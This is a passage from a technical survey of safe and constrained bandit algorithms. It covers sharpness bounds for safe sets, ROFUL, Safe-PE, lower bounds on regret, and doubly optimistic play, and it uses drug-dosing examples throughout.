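from the old corner. The vector (1, …, 1) has length √m, and (N′)⁻¹ stretches it by at most the condition number of N′. For a corner of angle α up to 90° in the plane, the condition number is 1/tan(α/2). The bound is then exact for a square but gives about 16.2r at 10°, where the true value is 11.5r.

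### Curved and non-convex sets

The polytope bound can also apply to curved sets, because they contain polytopes. Hutchinson and colleagues call a set polytope-sharp if each of its points belongs to a polytope that has a nonempty interior and lies within the set. Any point that remains after shrinking this polytope also remains after shrinking the whole set, so the bound applies at the original point.

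Every closed, bounded and convex set with a nonempty interior is polytope-sharp. Such a set contains a small cube. For any point y in the set, the convex hull of y and the cube (the smallest convex set that contains both) is a polytope, and it lies inside the set because the set is convex.

For convex sets, one can also calculate a constant directly, using a fact from *Directional Optimism*, where Hutchinson and colleagues apply it to a different problem. Let c be the centre of the largest ball in D. Move a point y towards c by a fraction q of the distance between them. By convexity, D contains a ball of radius qH around the new point. With q = r/H, this ball has radius r, so

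Sharp_D(r) ≤ (F/H) · r,

where F is the greatest distance from c to any point of D. The bound is exact for discs, squares and equilateral triangles. A long, thin set has a large ratio F/H, but its sharpness still falls in proportion to r.

Non-convex sets can also be polytope-sharp, such as an L-shaped region or two separate squares. A set with a cusp, where two curved edges meet at an angle of zero, is not polytope-sharp because no polytope with an interior fits into the tip.

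For non-convex sets, the results below also require that a single finite constant works for the whole set. Without this requirement, the definition does not guarantee that sharpness has a bound proportional to r. One counterexample is a square with infinitely many spikes attached to one side, the k-th with length 2^(−k) and width 4^(−k). Every point lies in a suitable polytope, but the spikes become ever narrower relative to their length, so no single constant covers them all, and the set's sharpness is of order √r.

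### From sharpness to regret

The regret bound uses the sharpness of Y, the set of responses that are both safe and achievable with the available actions. After T′ exploratory rounds, the relevant shrinkage is

r = 2√2 β_T L / √(2λ + λ₋T′),

where L is the maximum length of an action and λ₋ measures how evenly the exploratory actions cover all directions, as in Safe-LUCB. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret is at most

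2M√n LS · T′ + M(T − T′) · Sharp_Y(r) + M · max(H, 1) · β_T √( 8nd(T − T′) log(1 + TL²/(dλ)) ).

The theorem defines sharpness and H with cubes of half-width r instead of balls, because each entry of the response has its own confidence interval. Such a cube fits inside a ball of radius √n·r, so using cubes changes only the constants.

The three terms are the regret from exploration, the regret from safety and the estimation error. Exploration adds at most 2M√n LS regret per round, because any two responses are at most 2√n LS apart. The estimation error is Õ(√T), as in the unconstrained problem.

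The bound on the regret of safety uses the responses that remain when Y shrinks by r. The learner can achieve each of them with an action in the pessimistic set, so its optimistic prediction is at least as high as the reward of the remaining response closest to the best one. The distance between those two responses is at most Sharp_Y(r), and the reward changes by at most M per unit of distance. The exploration phase must be long enough for r to fall below H, since otherwise no response remains, so the learner has to know H or a positive lower bound on it.

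Limits on the actions can create sharp corners of their own, so the sharpness of E alone would not be enough. In the two-drug problem, the safe doses form a triangle, and their responses, written as (efficacy, toxicity), form another with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). The best safe response is (2, 1), where the response triangle has an angle of about 27° and a Euclidean sharpness of about 4.4r. The actual loss is smaller because the doctor knows the dose limits and needs caution only about toxicity. Lowering the toxicity limit by r moves the best response to (2 − 2r, 1 − r), which reduces the efficacy by 2r.

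When the sharpness is proportional to r, the regret of safety is of order T/√T′. Setting T′ = T^(2/3) balances this against the regret from exploration and gives total regret of Õ(T^(2/3)), the same rate as for Safe-LUCB. Here the learner observes the full response in every round, but the proof bounds the regret of safety using only the exploratory data.

The theorem does not require E to be connected, whereas SafeOpt could reach an optimum only through other safe actions. Because the response is linear in the action, the learner can estimate Θ from small doses well enough to certify as safe a treatment whose response lies in a separate part of E.

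### Cusps and the exponent

The same theorem covers sets whose sharpness falls more slowly than r, although Hutchinson and colleagues do not work out the rate. Suppose that the sharpness is of order r^p for some p between 0 and 1. Since r is of order 1/√T′, the cost of exploration and the regret of safety add up to order

T′ + T · T′^(−p/2).

The two are equal when T′ = T^(2/(2+p)), so the regret is

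Õ( T^(2/(2+p)) ).

With p = 1, this is the familiar T^(2/3).

The region 0 ≤ y ≤ x², with x between 0 and 1, has a cusp at the origin. Its height at distance x from the tip is x², so a ball of radius r fits only where x is at least about √(2r). The sharpness is of order √r, which makes p = ½ and the bound Õ(T^(4/5)). Reducing the uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.0001 brings the learner only ten times closer to the tip, from about 0.14 to 0.014.

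Ignoring constants and logarithms, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). A narrower cusp, 0 ≤ y ≤ x³, has p = 1/3 and a bound of Õ(T^(6/7)). If the best response lies at the end of a line with no width, no ball fits near it, so the sharpness does not tend to zero and the bound is linear in T.

A corner of a convex set therefore changes the constant in this bound, while a cusp changes the exponent. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, so they do not prove that every learner must lose this much near a cusp. Part of the exponent comes from the exploration phase. If a learner's uncertainty fell like 1/√t while it was already earning good rewards, its loss in round t would be of order t^(−p/2), or T^(1 − p/2) in total. This rough estimate gives √T for a corner and T^(3/4) for the cusp above, so the cusp would slow learning even without a separate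 exploration phase.

In the paper's only simulation, which concerns corners, Hutchinson and colleagues used three octahedra (solids with eight triangular faces) in a problem with three-dimensional actions and responses. Each octahedron extended 10 units from the centre along two axes and 10, 20 or 30 units along the third. The reward was the response along the third axis, so the best response lay at the tip of that axis. They did six runs per octahedron, each with 1,000 rounds, 100 of them exploratory.

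After exploration, regret grew more slowly than time. It also differed between the sets, which Hutchinson and colleagues regard as evidence that sharpness matters. But the sets differed in other ways too. The researchers meant all three to have the same maximum shrinkage of 10, but with Euclidean balls the values are about 5.8, 6.7 and 6.9. The Euclidean sharpness rises from about 1.7r to 3r and 4.4r, but the highest possible reward also triples, so some of the difference in regret may come from the scale of the rewards.

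### Choosing a direction before a dose

The exploration phase is unnecessary in the linear problem with constraint feedback, where OPLB already had Õ(d√T) regret. *Directional Optimism* reaches the same rate with ROFUL, the source of the scaling step in OSOCO and S-COLTS. Hutchinson and colleagues observe that, with linear rewards, if a combination of drugs has any benefit, a larger dose of the same combination has more. The best safe action is therefore always the longest safe action in its direction, and the learner must learn which direction is best and how far it can safely go.

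In each round, ROFUL selects the action x̃_t with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set. Like OSOCO, it then scales x̃_t down only as far as needed for safety, playing x_t = γ_t x̃_t with γ_t ≤ 1. If the constraint vector a has length at most S_a, any action of length b/S_a is safe from the start, so γ_t never needs to be smaller than b/S_a.

This method requires a star-convex action set, one that contains the whole segment from the origin to each of its points. Otherwise, the scaled action might not be available. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints (2024)* explains why some such condition is necessary. If the action set is a list of unrelated actions, playing the known safe one doesn't show whether the others are safe, so the learner can never safely try them.

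The regret of a round is the sum of the loss from choosing x̃_t and the loss from scaling it down. Since the optimistic set contains x⋆, the usual argument bounds the loss from the choice by 2β_t w_t(x̃_t). The proof needs the width of the action that the learner actually plays, which is smaller by the factor γ_t. The loss from the choice is thus at most

2β_t w_t(x_t)/γ_t ≤ (2S_a/b) · β_t w_t(x_t).

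The loss from scaling is at most ‖θ‖(1 − γ_t). By the inequality behind OSOCO, this is at most (2‖θ‖/b) · β_t w_t(x_t). Adding up the widths gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ ( 2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b ) · β_T √( 2dT log(1 + T/(λd)) ).

Hutchinson and colleagues also adapted OPLB's wider reward bonus to this problem, under the name GenOP. GenOP fixes its bonus in advance for the worst case, while ROFUL's scaling depends on the data. The leading factor in GenOP's bound is 2(S_θ + b)/b, where S_θ is an upper limit on the length of θ that the learner has in advance. Suppose b = 1, S_a = 2 and S_θ = 3. If θ has length 1, the factor is 6 for ROFUL and 8 for GenOP. If θ has length 3, ROFUL's factor rises to 10 and GenOP's stays at 8.

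The experiments partly support this comparison. In 30 random problems with ten possible directions and limits b between 0.25 and 1, ROFUL had lower average regret than GenOP. With limits between 0.05 and 0.25, the averages were similar, but GenOP's results varied less.

The shape of the action set also determines how hard each round is to compute. *Convex Methods for Constrained Linear Bandits (2023)* points out that standard safe algorithms solve a non-convex problem in every round, and develops alternatives that solve only convex ones. Hutchinson and colleagues avoided the non-convex problem in their experiments with ten directions because they could check each direction separately.

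### When one direction is clearly best

If the direction gap g is positive, so that the best safe action clearly beats every other direction, ROFUL rarely chooses a wrong one.

To see why, let v_t be the longest truly safe action in the direction that ROFUL plays in round t. If the direction is right, v_t = x⋆ and the difference θᵀ(x⋆ − v_t) is zero. If it is wrong, the difference is at least g. The argument from the regret bound also shows that this difference is at most (4S/b)β_t w_t(x_t), where S is the larger of S_a and S_θ. A wrong direction therefore requires an action of large width, and the sum of the squared widths is limited. The number of rounds with a wrong direction is at most

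B = ( 32S²β_T² d / (b²g²) ) · log(1 + T/(λd)).

For a fixed gap, this grows only like a power of log T.

A variant called PD-ROFUL uses this result to reduce the effect of the dimension. It runs ROFUL until it has played some direction more than B times. That direction must be the best one, since all wrong directions together account for at most B rounds. This phase takes at most 2B + 1 rounds. PD-ROFUL then restarts with only one question left, how far to go in the chosen direction, as in the one-drug example. Its regret is

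Õ( d²/(b²g) + √T/b ),

so d no longer multiplies √T. The √T remains because the learner still has to locate the edge of the safe set.

The gap is positive only for some shapes. It is zero for any convex set of safe actions with more than one direction, for the same reason as in the two-drug example.

Even with a gap of 1, as when patients cannot take the two drugs together, the guarantee is useful only over a long run. With b = 1, S = 2.5, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, B is about 156,000 for a million patients. With a gap of 0.1, B would be a hundred times larger and exceed the length of the trial. PD-ROFUL also needs to know g. To test the algorithm, Hutchinson and colleagues had to change their simulation settings so that the algorithm's first phase would end before the run did.

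### A small number of directions

Another special case is a finite star-convex set, which consists of k line segments that start at the origin. A doctor who can prescribe any dose of one of k drugs, or of k fixed mixtures, has such a set. For this problem, Hutchinson and colleagues propose Safe-PE, with regret

Õ( √(dT)/b² ).

The number of directions appears only in logarithms. With 100 separate drugs, for example, d = 100, and √d is a tenth of d.

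Safe-PE works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. During a phase, it considers the longest certainly safe action in each remaining direction and repeatedly plays the one with the greatest width. At the end, it drops directions whose estimated reward is too low and calculates how far it can safely go in the others. The rule for dropping directions must be lenient, since a direction may look poor only because the learner cannot yet safely play a long enough action in it.

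The saving comes from narrower confidence intervals. The usual radius β_t contains a factor of √d because the learner's actions depend on earlier noise and the intervals must cover every direction. In Safe-PE, the actions within a phase depend on their widths, which the learner can calculate without seeing any outcomes from that phase. Assuming independent noise, a simpler interval is then valid for each of the k directions, with radius

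ρ√( 2 log(4kJ/δ) ) + √λ S,

where J is the number of phases and ρ measures the noise. One interval per direction is enough, since changing the dose changes the prediction and its error in the same proportion.

The advantage disappears when there are too many directions. If they point to all the corners of a d-dimensional cube, k is 2^d, log k is proportional to d, and the bound returns to d√T. A strict limit also offsets the advantage, because Safe-PE's bound contains 1/b² and ROFUL's contains 1/b. With 100 drugs and b = 0.1, the extra factor of 10 cancels the saving from the dimension, ignoring constants. In a simulation with ten separate directions and three runs, ROFUL clearly outperformed Safe-PE, although ROFUL has the weaker bound. Algorithms that eliminate actions in phases often do worse in practice than optimistic ones, even when their guarantees are better.

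### Convex limits on several effects

ROFUL also works with the vector responses from the start of this section if E is convex and the reward is linear. Hutchinson and colleagues call this setting "linked convex constraints". The learner observes noisy values of the reward and all n entries of the response, and E contains a ball of some radius r₀ around the origin. The action set must again be star-convex.

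The plausible responses to an action x form a box that extends β_t w_t(x) from the estimate in each direction. The optimistic set contains the actions whose box intersects E, and the pessimistic set contains those whose box lies inside E.

To bound the scaling, let u be a point of E in the box of the proposal x̃_t. Scaling the proposal by α also scales the box, and every point of the smaller box lies within 2√n · αβ_t w_t(x̃_t) of αu. By the same fact that bounded the sharpness of convex sets, E contains a ball of radius (1 − α)r₀ around αu. The whole box therefore lies inside E when

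2√n · αβ_t w_t(x̃_t) ≤ (1 − α)r₀.

Solving for the largest α and rewriting the result in terms of the action played gives

1 − γ_t ≤ (2√n/r₀) · β_t w_t(x_t).

This has the same form as for a single linear constraint, with r₀/√n in place of b. The regret is at most

( 2√n(S_θ + S_a)/r₀ ) · β_T √( 2dT log(1 + T/(λd)) ),

where S_a now limits the length of each row of Θ. Corners of E do not appear in the bound, and their angles do not affect the exponent. A long, thin set has a small r₀ for its length, which raises the constant. In 30 random problems with a disc as the safe set, ROFUL's regret divided by √t levelled off over 100,000 rounds, as the bound predicts.

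ROFUL thus improves the earlier T^(2/3) bound to √T for linear rewards and convex sets E. The constraint feedback is the same in both cases, so the T^(2/3) rate for these problems comes from the exploration phase and its analysis. The published result does not cover a general reward f(Θx), although the method appears to extend to it. The learner could choose the proposal and plausible matrix with the highest reward among pairs whose predicted response lies in E, then scale the proposal as before. Since f changes by at most M per unit of distance, the prediction error and the scaling would still add regret of at most a constant times the width of the action played.

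Non-convex sets E are harder because scaling a response towards the origin may take it out of E, for instance if E is a ring or two separate regions. The proof still works whenever E contains the segment from every point of the small ball to every point of E, which allows some non-convex shapes, such as a plus sign. For other polytope-sharp sets, the T^(2/3) bound still holds, and for the cusp the bound is T^(4/5).

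### Gaps in the set of available actions

The action set itself can also be non-convex while the constraint stays linear. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car at a junction. The car can drive slowly and let the traffic pass, or accelerate hard and merge first, but anything in between would cause a collision. The line from a fast action to a slow one passes through actions that the car's collision-avoidance system rules out, so the set is not star-convex.

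The setting is reinforcement learning, in which each action also affects the situation the learner faces next. There are K episodes of H steps each, and the expected cost of every step must stay below a limit τ. Cost and reward are linear in d features of the situation and action. In each situation, the learner knows one safe action with zero cost.

Roknilamouki and colleagues assume two local properties instead of star-convexity. All feature values within a small distance ε of the known safe action must be available, so the learner can explore there in every direction. For any action whose cost is within ι of the limit τ, the set must also contain the segment from that action towards the safe action, up to the point where the cost falls to τ − ι. Elsewhere the set can have any shape.

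These properties help because exploration can reduce the uncertainty about every action's cost to below ι. The learner can then certify actions that cost well below τ − ι unchanged, and use the available part of the segment to scale back those closer to the limit. The algorithm, NCS-LSVI, therefore starts with random actions around the known safe one and then chooses optimistically.

Its regret grows like √K, up to logarithms, with a factor of 1 + 1/τ, the same dependence on the slack as in OPLB's bound. Exploration adds a term of order 1/(ε²ι²), which does not grow with K but can be very large when ε or ι is small. The learner does not have to balance exploration against a safety loss that shrinks only gradually, so it avoids the exponent 2/3.

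In reinforcement learning, the exploration phase also makes the estimated safe set stable enough for confidence bounds on future rewards to work. If the action set has gaps, a tiny change in the estimated constraint can add or remove a whole group of actions, and with it much of the reward that the learner expects in later steps. The bounds must hold for all such possibilities at once. Roknilamouki and colleagues also correct a 2021 analysis of the star-convex case, which had wrongly treated the set of permitted actions as fixed. In their simulation of a car merging into traffic, the regret was sublinear.

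## Lower bounds, and what is gained by allowing violations

The regret bounds for algorithms such as OPLB are upper bounds. They limit the regret of one algorithm, but another might have much less. A lower bound is an amount of regret that every algorithm must incur on at least one problem of a given kind. If the two bounds match up to constants and logarithmic factors, no algorithm can achieve a better rate unless the problem changes, for instance by allowing more observations or some violations.

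### Two toxicities that the data cannot distinguish

Suppose a doctor chooses doses x of a drug, each between 0 and 1, and knows that the reward is exactly x. The expected toxicity is ax, the limit is 1, and each measurement of toxicity has normal noise with standard deviation 1. The doctor knows that a is either 1 or 1 + ε. If a = 1, the best safe dose is the full dose, which is exactly at the toxicity limit. If a = 1 + ε, no dose above 1/(1 + ε) is safe.

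A measurement at dose x has mean x in the first case and (1 + ε)x in the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two distributions, is therefore ε²x²/2. Summed over all patients, it is at most ε²T/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most the square root of half this total, and so by at most ε√T/2. For ε = 1/√T, this bound is ½.

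Suppose a doctor obeys the limit throughout the trial with probability at least 0.9 in both cases. If a = 1 + ε, all doses stay at or below 1/(1 + ε) with at least that probability. If a = 1, the doses must then stay that low with probability at least 0.4. When they do, each patient loses at least ε/2 compared with a full dose, so the regret is at least √T/2. With 10,000 patients, ε is 0.01, each patient loses about 0.01, and the total loss is about 100.

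Without the toxicity limit, the doctor would give every patient a full dose and have no regret. If the doctor knew only that a full dose changes the outcome by either +1 or −1, the expected regret would still stay below a constant, since the probability of a wrong guess falls exponentially with the number of patients. When a = 1, the limit does not exclude any dose, so the doctor's regret is of order √T only because the doctor cannot prove from the data that the best dose is safe.

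The √T term in the bound for PD-ROFUL is therefore unavoidable, even when the direction gap is positive.

### How the slack enters the lower bound

Pacchiano and colleagues prove a lower bound for K separate actions, where K is at least 4. Let s be the slack of the known safe action and

B = max( √((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6s²) ).

If T is at least K − 1 and at least 24eB, where e ≈ 2.718, then for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret is at least B. The constants are less reliable than the order of growth, because the proof uses rewards of up to 4 although the model limits them to 1.

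The first part of the maximum is the usual lower bound without safety constraints. The second part comes from two problems that differ in the cost of one action. In the first problem, this action's cost is 2s above the limit, and the best policy mixes two other actions. In the second, its cost is s below the limit, and the best policy always plays it. Telling the two costs apart takes on the order of 1/s² plays of the action, and in the first problem each such play loses a fixed amount of reward.

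Their upper bound for the same kind of problem is

(1 + 2/s) · ( 2√(2KT log(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T log(2/δ) log(4KT/δ)) ).

The slack multiplies √T in the upper bound, but in the lower bound it appears only in a separate term that does not grow with T. Constants aside, the two terms of the lower bound are equal when s is (KT)^(−1/4), which is about 0.02 for four actions and a million rounds. For any larger slack, the lower bound is the same as without a safety constraint. The upper bound is also loose at this scale. With s = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it exceeds 1.1 million, but regret over a million rounds cannot exceed a million when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

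A small change to the one-drug problem shows that the factor 1/s is not just a weakness of the upper bound. Let the limit be s, and let the toxicity of a full dose be either s or s + ε, again with ε = 1/√T. The empty dose has slack s. The measurements still differ by at most ε, so they are as hard to tell apart as before. In the second case, however, the largest safe dose is s/(s + ε). A doctor who stays at or below this dose in the first case loses

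ε/(s + ε) ≥ ε/(2s)

per patient, as long as s is at least ε. With probability at least 0.4, the regret is therefore at least √T/(2s).

OPLB's setting includes this problem if the doctor can choose only between no dose and a full dose. The policy then gives a full dose with probability x, and the calculation does not change. The dependence of OPLB's bound on T and s is therefore the best possible in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. The argument requires the noise to stay the same size when the limit is small. If the noise shrank in proportion to s, the doctor could measure small toxicities with the same relative precision, and the factor would disappear.

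### When T^(2/3) is unavoidable

When the learner receives feedback on the constraint, the lower bound of order √T matches the upper bounds. In the problem Amani and colleagues studied in 2019, the learner observes rewards but never the constraint, and Safe-LUCB has regret Õ(T^(2/3)) when the constraint is tight. They left open whether a better algorithm exists.

Partial monitoring, a family of problems in which the learner's observations need not reveal the reward of the action it has just played, offers a useful comparison. For example, a spam filter may find out whether a message was spam only if someone is paid to read it. If two sorting rules differ in quality by ε, finding the better one takes about 1/ε² paid checks, each with a fixed cost. Without these checks, the filter may lose ε on every message, or εT over T messages. In the hardest case, where ε is about T^(−1/3), both losses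 are of order T^(2/3). For games with finitely many actions and outcomes, T^(2/3) is the best possible rate when the information needed to choose between good actions comes only from playing clearly worse actions.

The same thing can happen in the 2019 problem, as the following example proves. The actions are the points x = (x₁, x₂) with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1. The expected reward is

x₁ − m·x₂,

and every action must satisfy m·x₁ ≤ ½. The learner knows everything except m, which is either ½ or (1 + ε)/2. In the notation of Amani and colleagues, μ = (−1, m), c = ½, and the matrix B turns x into (0, x₁). The example satisfies all their assumptions.

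If m = ½, the best safe action is (1, 0), with reward 1, and the constraint is exactly tight. If m = (1 + ε)/2, x₁ must not exceed 1/(1 + ε). Playing (1, 0), or any shorter action in the same direction, reveals nothing about m, because the reward of such an action is x₁ in both cases. To learn about m, the learner has to play an action with x₂ ≠ 0. Since x₁ is at most 1 − |x₂|, the loss of such an action when m = ½ is

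1 − x₁ + x₂/2 ≥ |x₂| + x₂/2 ≥ |x₂|/2.

Gathering information therefore adds regret. Staying cautious does too, because when m = ½ and ε is at most 1, every action with x₁ ≤ 1/(1 + ε) incurs regret of at least ε/4.

Let R be the learner's expected regret when m = ½, and let the noise again be normal with standard deviation 1. The divergence from one round is ε²x₂²/8. Because x₂² ≤ |x₂| and the values of |x₂| sum to at most 2R on average, the total divergence is at most ε²R/4. There are now two possibilities:

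- R is at least 1/(2ε²).
- R is smaller than that. The divergence is then below 1/8, and by Pinsker's inequality all probabilities differ by less than ¼. A learner that is safe throughout with probability at least ¾ when m = (1 + ε)/2 then keeps x₁ at or below 1/(1 + ε) with probability at least ½ when m = ½. Its regret is at least ½ · T · ε/4 = εT/8.

With ε = T^(−1/3), both cases give

R ≥ T^(2/3)/8.

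Therefore, no algorithm that satisfies the safety requirement can guarantee Õ(√T) regret in the 2019 problem, and Safe-LUCB has the best possible exponent for a tight constraint. The √T bounds for learners with constraint feedback still hold. If the learner in the example could measure m·x₁, it would learn m by playing actions close to (1, 0), which earn almost the full reward. The lower bound also doesn't apply to every matrix B. In the two-drug version, toxicity was a known fraction of efficacy, so the doctor could learn drug B's toxicity from its rewards and did not have to give up reward to learn it.

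### Large gaps between corners

Another way to change the problem is to allow violations. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) studies what a learner gains from this. The safe set is a polytope defined by known and unknown linear constraints. The learner observes noisy values of the reward and of every unknown constraint.

They measure two totals. The first adds up how far each round's reward falls short of the best safe action's, counting rounds that beat it as zero. The second adds up each round's largest excess over any limit, counting safe rounds as zero. Because of these zeros, treating one patient well within the limits cannot offset another's overdose, nor can the extra benefit of an overdose offset a weak treatment.

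When the learner knows the whole polytope, its regret can be much lower than √T on easy problems. An optimistic learner always plays one of the polytope's finitely many corners. If every other corner is worse than the best one by at least a fixed gap, the regret is of order log²T divided by the gap. One might expect the same bound when the constraints are unknown, if every wrong corner either earns far too little or far exceeds a limit.

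Chen and colleagues use another one-drug problem to show that this is false. Doses lie between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the unknown constraint is ax ≤ ¼, where a is (1 − κ)/2 or (1 + κ)/2 for some κ up to ¼. The corners are 0, 1 and the best safe dose, which is close to ½. A dose of 0 gives at least 0.4 less reward than the best safe dose, and a dose of 1 puts ax at least 1/8 over the limit, so both are easy to rule out.

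The hard part is locating the remaining corner. The best safe doses under the two values of a differ by about κ. Every dose at or below their midpoint loses at least κ/2 if a is the smaller value, and every dose above it exceeds the limit by at least κ/4 if a is the larger value. For κ of order 1/√T, the learner cannot determine from the data which value is right. It therefore has either regret of order √T when a is the smaller value or total violations of order √T when a is the larger value. Usual lower bounds for bandits rely on a second action that is almost as good as the best one, whereas here the learner knows which corner is best but not exactly where it is.

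Allowing violations thus cannot reduce both totals below √T, but it lets the learner choose which one to reduce.

This obstacle disappears when the list of actions is finite. Chen and colleagues prove that both totals are then of order d² log²T/Γ, where Γ is the smallest gap in reward or safety between the best safe action and any other action. For example, a doctor choosing among ten fixed dose levels needs to know whether each level is safe, but doesn't need to find the exact dose at which toxicity reaches the limit.

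### Doubly optimistic play

The DOSLB algorithm is optimistic about both reward and safety. It plays the action in the optimistic set with the highest optimistic reward. ROFUL would propose the same action but then scale it down. DOSLB skips the scaling, so it needs no known safe action, and its bounds contain no slack term.

In the earlier one-drug example, with a = 2 and a limit of 1, the cautious doctor knew a to within 0.2 after 100 patients and gave a dose of 0.455, below the best safe dose of 0.5. A doubly optimistic doctor would give 1/1.8, or 0.556. This dose works better than the best safe dose, so there is no regret, but its toxicity is 1.11, which exceeds the limit. As the estimate of a improves, both doses approach 0.5, where toxicity equals the limit.

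In general, let u_t = 2β_t w_t(x_t) be the learner's uncertainty about the action x_t it plays. Optimism ensures that f(x_t) is at least f(x⋆) − u_t and that x_t violates each constraint by at most u_t. Summing the widths in the usual way bounds both total regret and total violation by Õ(d√T).

The regret bound can be much smaller than this, because the learner soon learns which constraints matter. Each action DOSLB plays is a corner of some plausible polytope, so it makes at least d constraints tight under plausible parameters. Chen and colleagues show that the learner can pick the wrong constraints only when u_t is large.

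Take their example, which has reward x₁ + 2x₂ and an unknown constraint x₂ ≤ ½. The known constraints are x₁ ≥ x₂, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0. The best safe action is (1, ½), with reward 2, where the unknown constraint meets x₁ = 1. The unknown constraint also meets x₁ = x₂ at (½, ½), with reward 1.5. If the learner is uncertain by u, it may mistake the location of this wrong corner by u in each coordinate, which can raise the reward of the action it plays to at most 1.5 + 3u. Optimism requires a reward of at least 2 − u. Both can hold only if

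1.5 + 3u ≥ 2 − u, or u ≥ 1/8.

The known constraints meet at (1, 1), which is 0.5 over the limit, so the learner can play there only if u is at least 0.5.

Let Ξ be the smallest such threshold over all wrong sets of constraints, which is 1/8 in the example. Since the squares of u_t have a bounded sum, the learner chooses a wrong set in at most about d² log²T/Ξ² rounds. In the other rounds, it plays a slightly misplaced version of the right corner. Chen and colleagues prove that this action earns at least as much as x⋆, although it may be over a limit by up to u_t. With high probability, the totals are

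regret: O(d² log²T/Ξ), violations: Õ(d√T).

This result holds if the directions of any d constraints that are tight at x⋆ are independent and the noise isn't confined to a lower-dimensional space. The paper also proves that the factor 1/Ξ is necessary.

The violations are smaller still if the limits have some tolerance. For any ε > 0, if only the part of each violation above ε counts, the total is of order d² log²T/min(Ξ, ε), and the algorithm does not need to know ε. Chen and colleagues argue that many limits have such a tolerance. For instance, a slightly larger drop in a liver-function score has practically the same effect on a patient. A limit on expected toxicity also allows some patients to have harmful side effects even when the doctor obeys it exactly.

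They expect a tolerance to be of little use to cautious algorithms, whose regret would remain of order √T. The one-drug example suggests that this depends on how the algorithm uses the tolerance. Suppose the cautious doctor may allow toxicity up to 1.1 instead of 1. After 100 patients, the highest plausible toxicity is 2.2 per unit, so the largest dose certain to stay within 1.1 is 1.1/2.2 = 0.5, which is already the best dose under the original limit. The doctor then incurs no more regret against that dose, and toxicity never exceeds 1.1 for any patient. The optimistic doctor can't guarantee this for early patients, who may receive doses far above the limit.

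In simulations of the two-dimensional example, Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with Safe-LTS over 10,000 rounds, averaging over 30 runs. Safe-LTS obeyed the limit but had a regret of more than 7,000, about a third of the highest possible total reward. DOSLB had almost no regret, but its violations added up to about 800. This is an average of 0.08 per round, or 16% of the limit of 0.5, so a doctor who could tolerate only small excesses might not accept it. When only the excess above a tolerance of 0.05 was counted, the total almost stopped growing after 5,000 rounds. The comparison uses a single problem, and Safe-LTS deliberately samples with extra noise.

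DOSLB is also slow when there are many unknown constraints. Its practical version solves (2d)^(U+1) convex problems per round for U unknown constraints, which is 16 in the example but 8,000 with ten dimensions and two unknown constraints. This version adds a factor of √d to the bounds.

### Violations that cancel, and violations across gaps

Some algorithms allow violations in individual rounds as long as safer rounds make up for them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm by Liu and others that brings the running total of violations to zero or below after an initial period and keeps it there. It must be given in advance the margin by which some action can satisfy the constraints. A limit on the running total suits a budget, but "zero violation" in this sense does not mean that every later patient is safe. Safer rounds can't offset violations in DOSLB's total, but that total may keep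 growing like √T.

CONFIG applies double optimism to nonlinear functions modelled with Gaussian processes. It chooses the action with the highest optimistic reward among those that some plausible constraint function would allow. As in the linear case, the loss in a round is at most 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t) for the reward model, and the excess over the limit is at most the same expression for the constraint model. Summed over T rounds, each is therefore at most of order β_T√(Tγ_T), where γ_T is the information gain of the corresponding model.

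For some nonlinear problems, allowing violations changes the regret by much more than a logarithmic factor or an exponent. In the stimulator example, the best setting lay in a second safe interval, which a learner that had to stay safe could not reach. A doubly optimistic learner can try the settings in between, find that they are unsafe and go on to the second interval. It needs no safe seed and can have sublinear regret against the best safe setting overall. However, some patients would receive painful stimulation, which the original application was meant to prevent.

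### Staying close to a baseline policy

Another kind of safety requires the learner to do almost as well as a trusted baseline. The learner may fall behind the baseline by only a constant amount over the entire run, whereas the conservative bandits described earlier may lose a fixed fraction of the baseline's reward. There is no limit on individual actions. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies this requirement in adversarial bandits, where an adversary chooses a reward between 0 and 1 for each of K actions in each round, and the learner sees only the reward of the action it plays.

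The baseline is a fixed probability distribution over the actions, and δ here is the smallest probability it gives to any action, not the probability that a guarantee fails. If the baseline chooses uniformly among K actions, δ is 1/K. If it always plays the same action, δ is zero, and a 2015 result by Lattimore implies that the goal is impossible. A learner that loses at most a constant against a single action must have linear regret against the others, because it can hardly ever try them and so may never notice that one has become better.

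For a positive δ of at most 1/K, Müller and colleagues give an algorithm that loses at most 1 in expectation against the baseline and has Õ(√T/δ) regret against the best fixed strategy. They also prove a lower bound. For some baseline with minimum probability δ, any learner that loses at most a constant against the baseline must, for some sequence of rewards, have regret of at least order

√(T/δ) − δ^(−3/4) T^(1/4).

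The first term dominates in long runs. To see where it comes from, suppose the baseline plays one action with probability δ, and this action is either better or worse than all the others by ε. If it is worse, every play beyond the baseline's share of about δT adds ε to the learner's loss against the baseline. With a constant allowance, the learner can make only about 1/ε extra plays, but it needs about 1/ε² observations to find out which case it is in. When ε is about 1/√(δT), the baseline's share provides barely enough observations, and the allowance adds few. If the action is better, the learner still plays it far too rarely and loses about εT = √(T/δ). With a million rounds and δ = 0.01, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

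The algorithm mixes the baseline with an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret is at most R. It follows the ordinary algorithm with probability 1/R in the first phase and doubles this probability in each new phase. In phase k, it can therefore lose at most 2^(k−1) against the baseline. A phase ends when the estimates show that the baseline is more than 2R behind the best strategy. The ordinary algorithm is at most R behind that strategy, so it is at least R ahead of the baseline, and the mixture is at least 2^(k−1) ahead. If the mixture reaches phase 4, for instance, it has gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and can lose at most 8 in that phase, for a net loss of at most 1.

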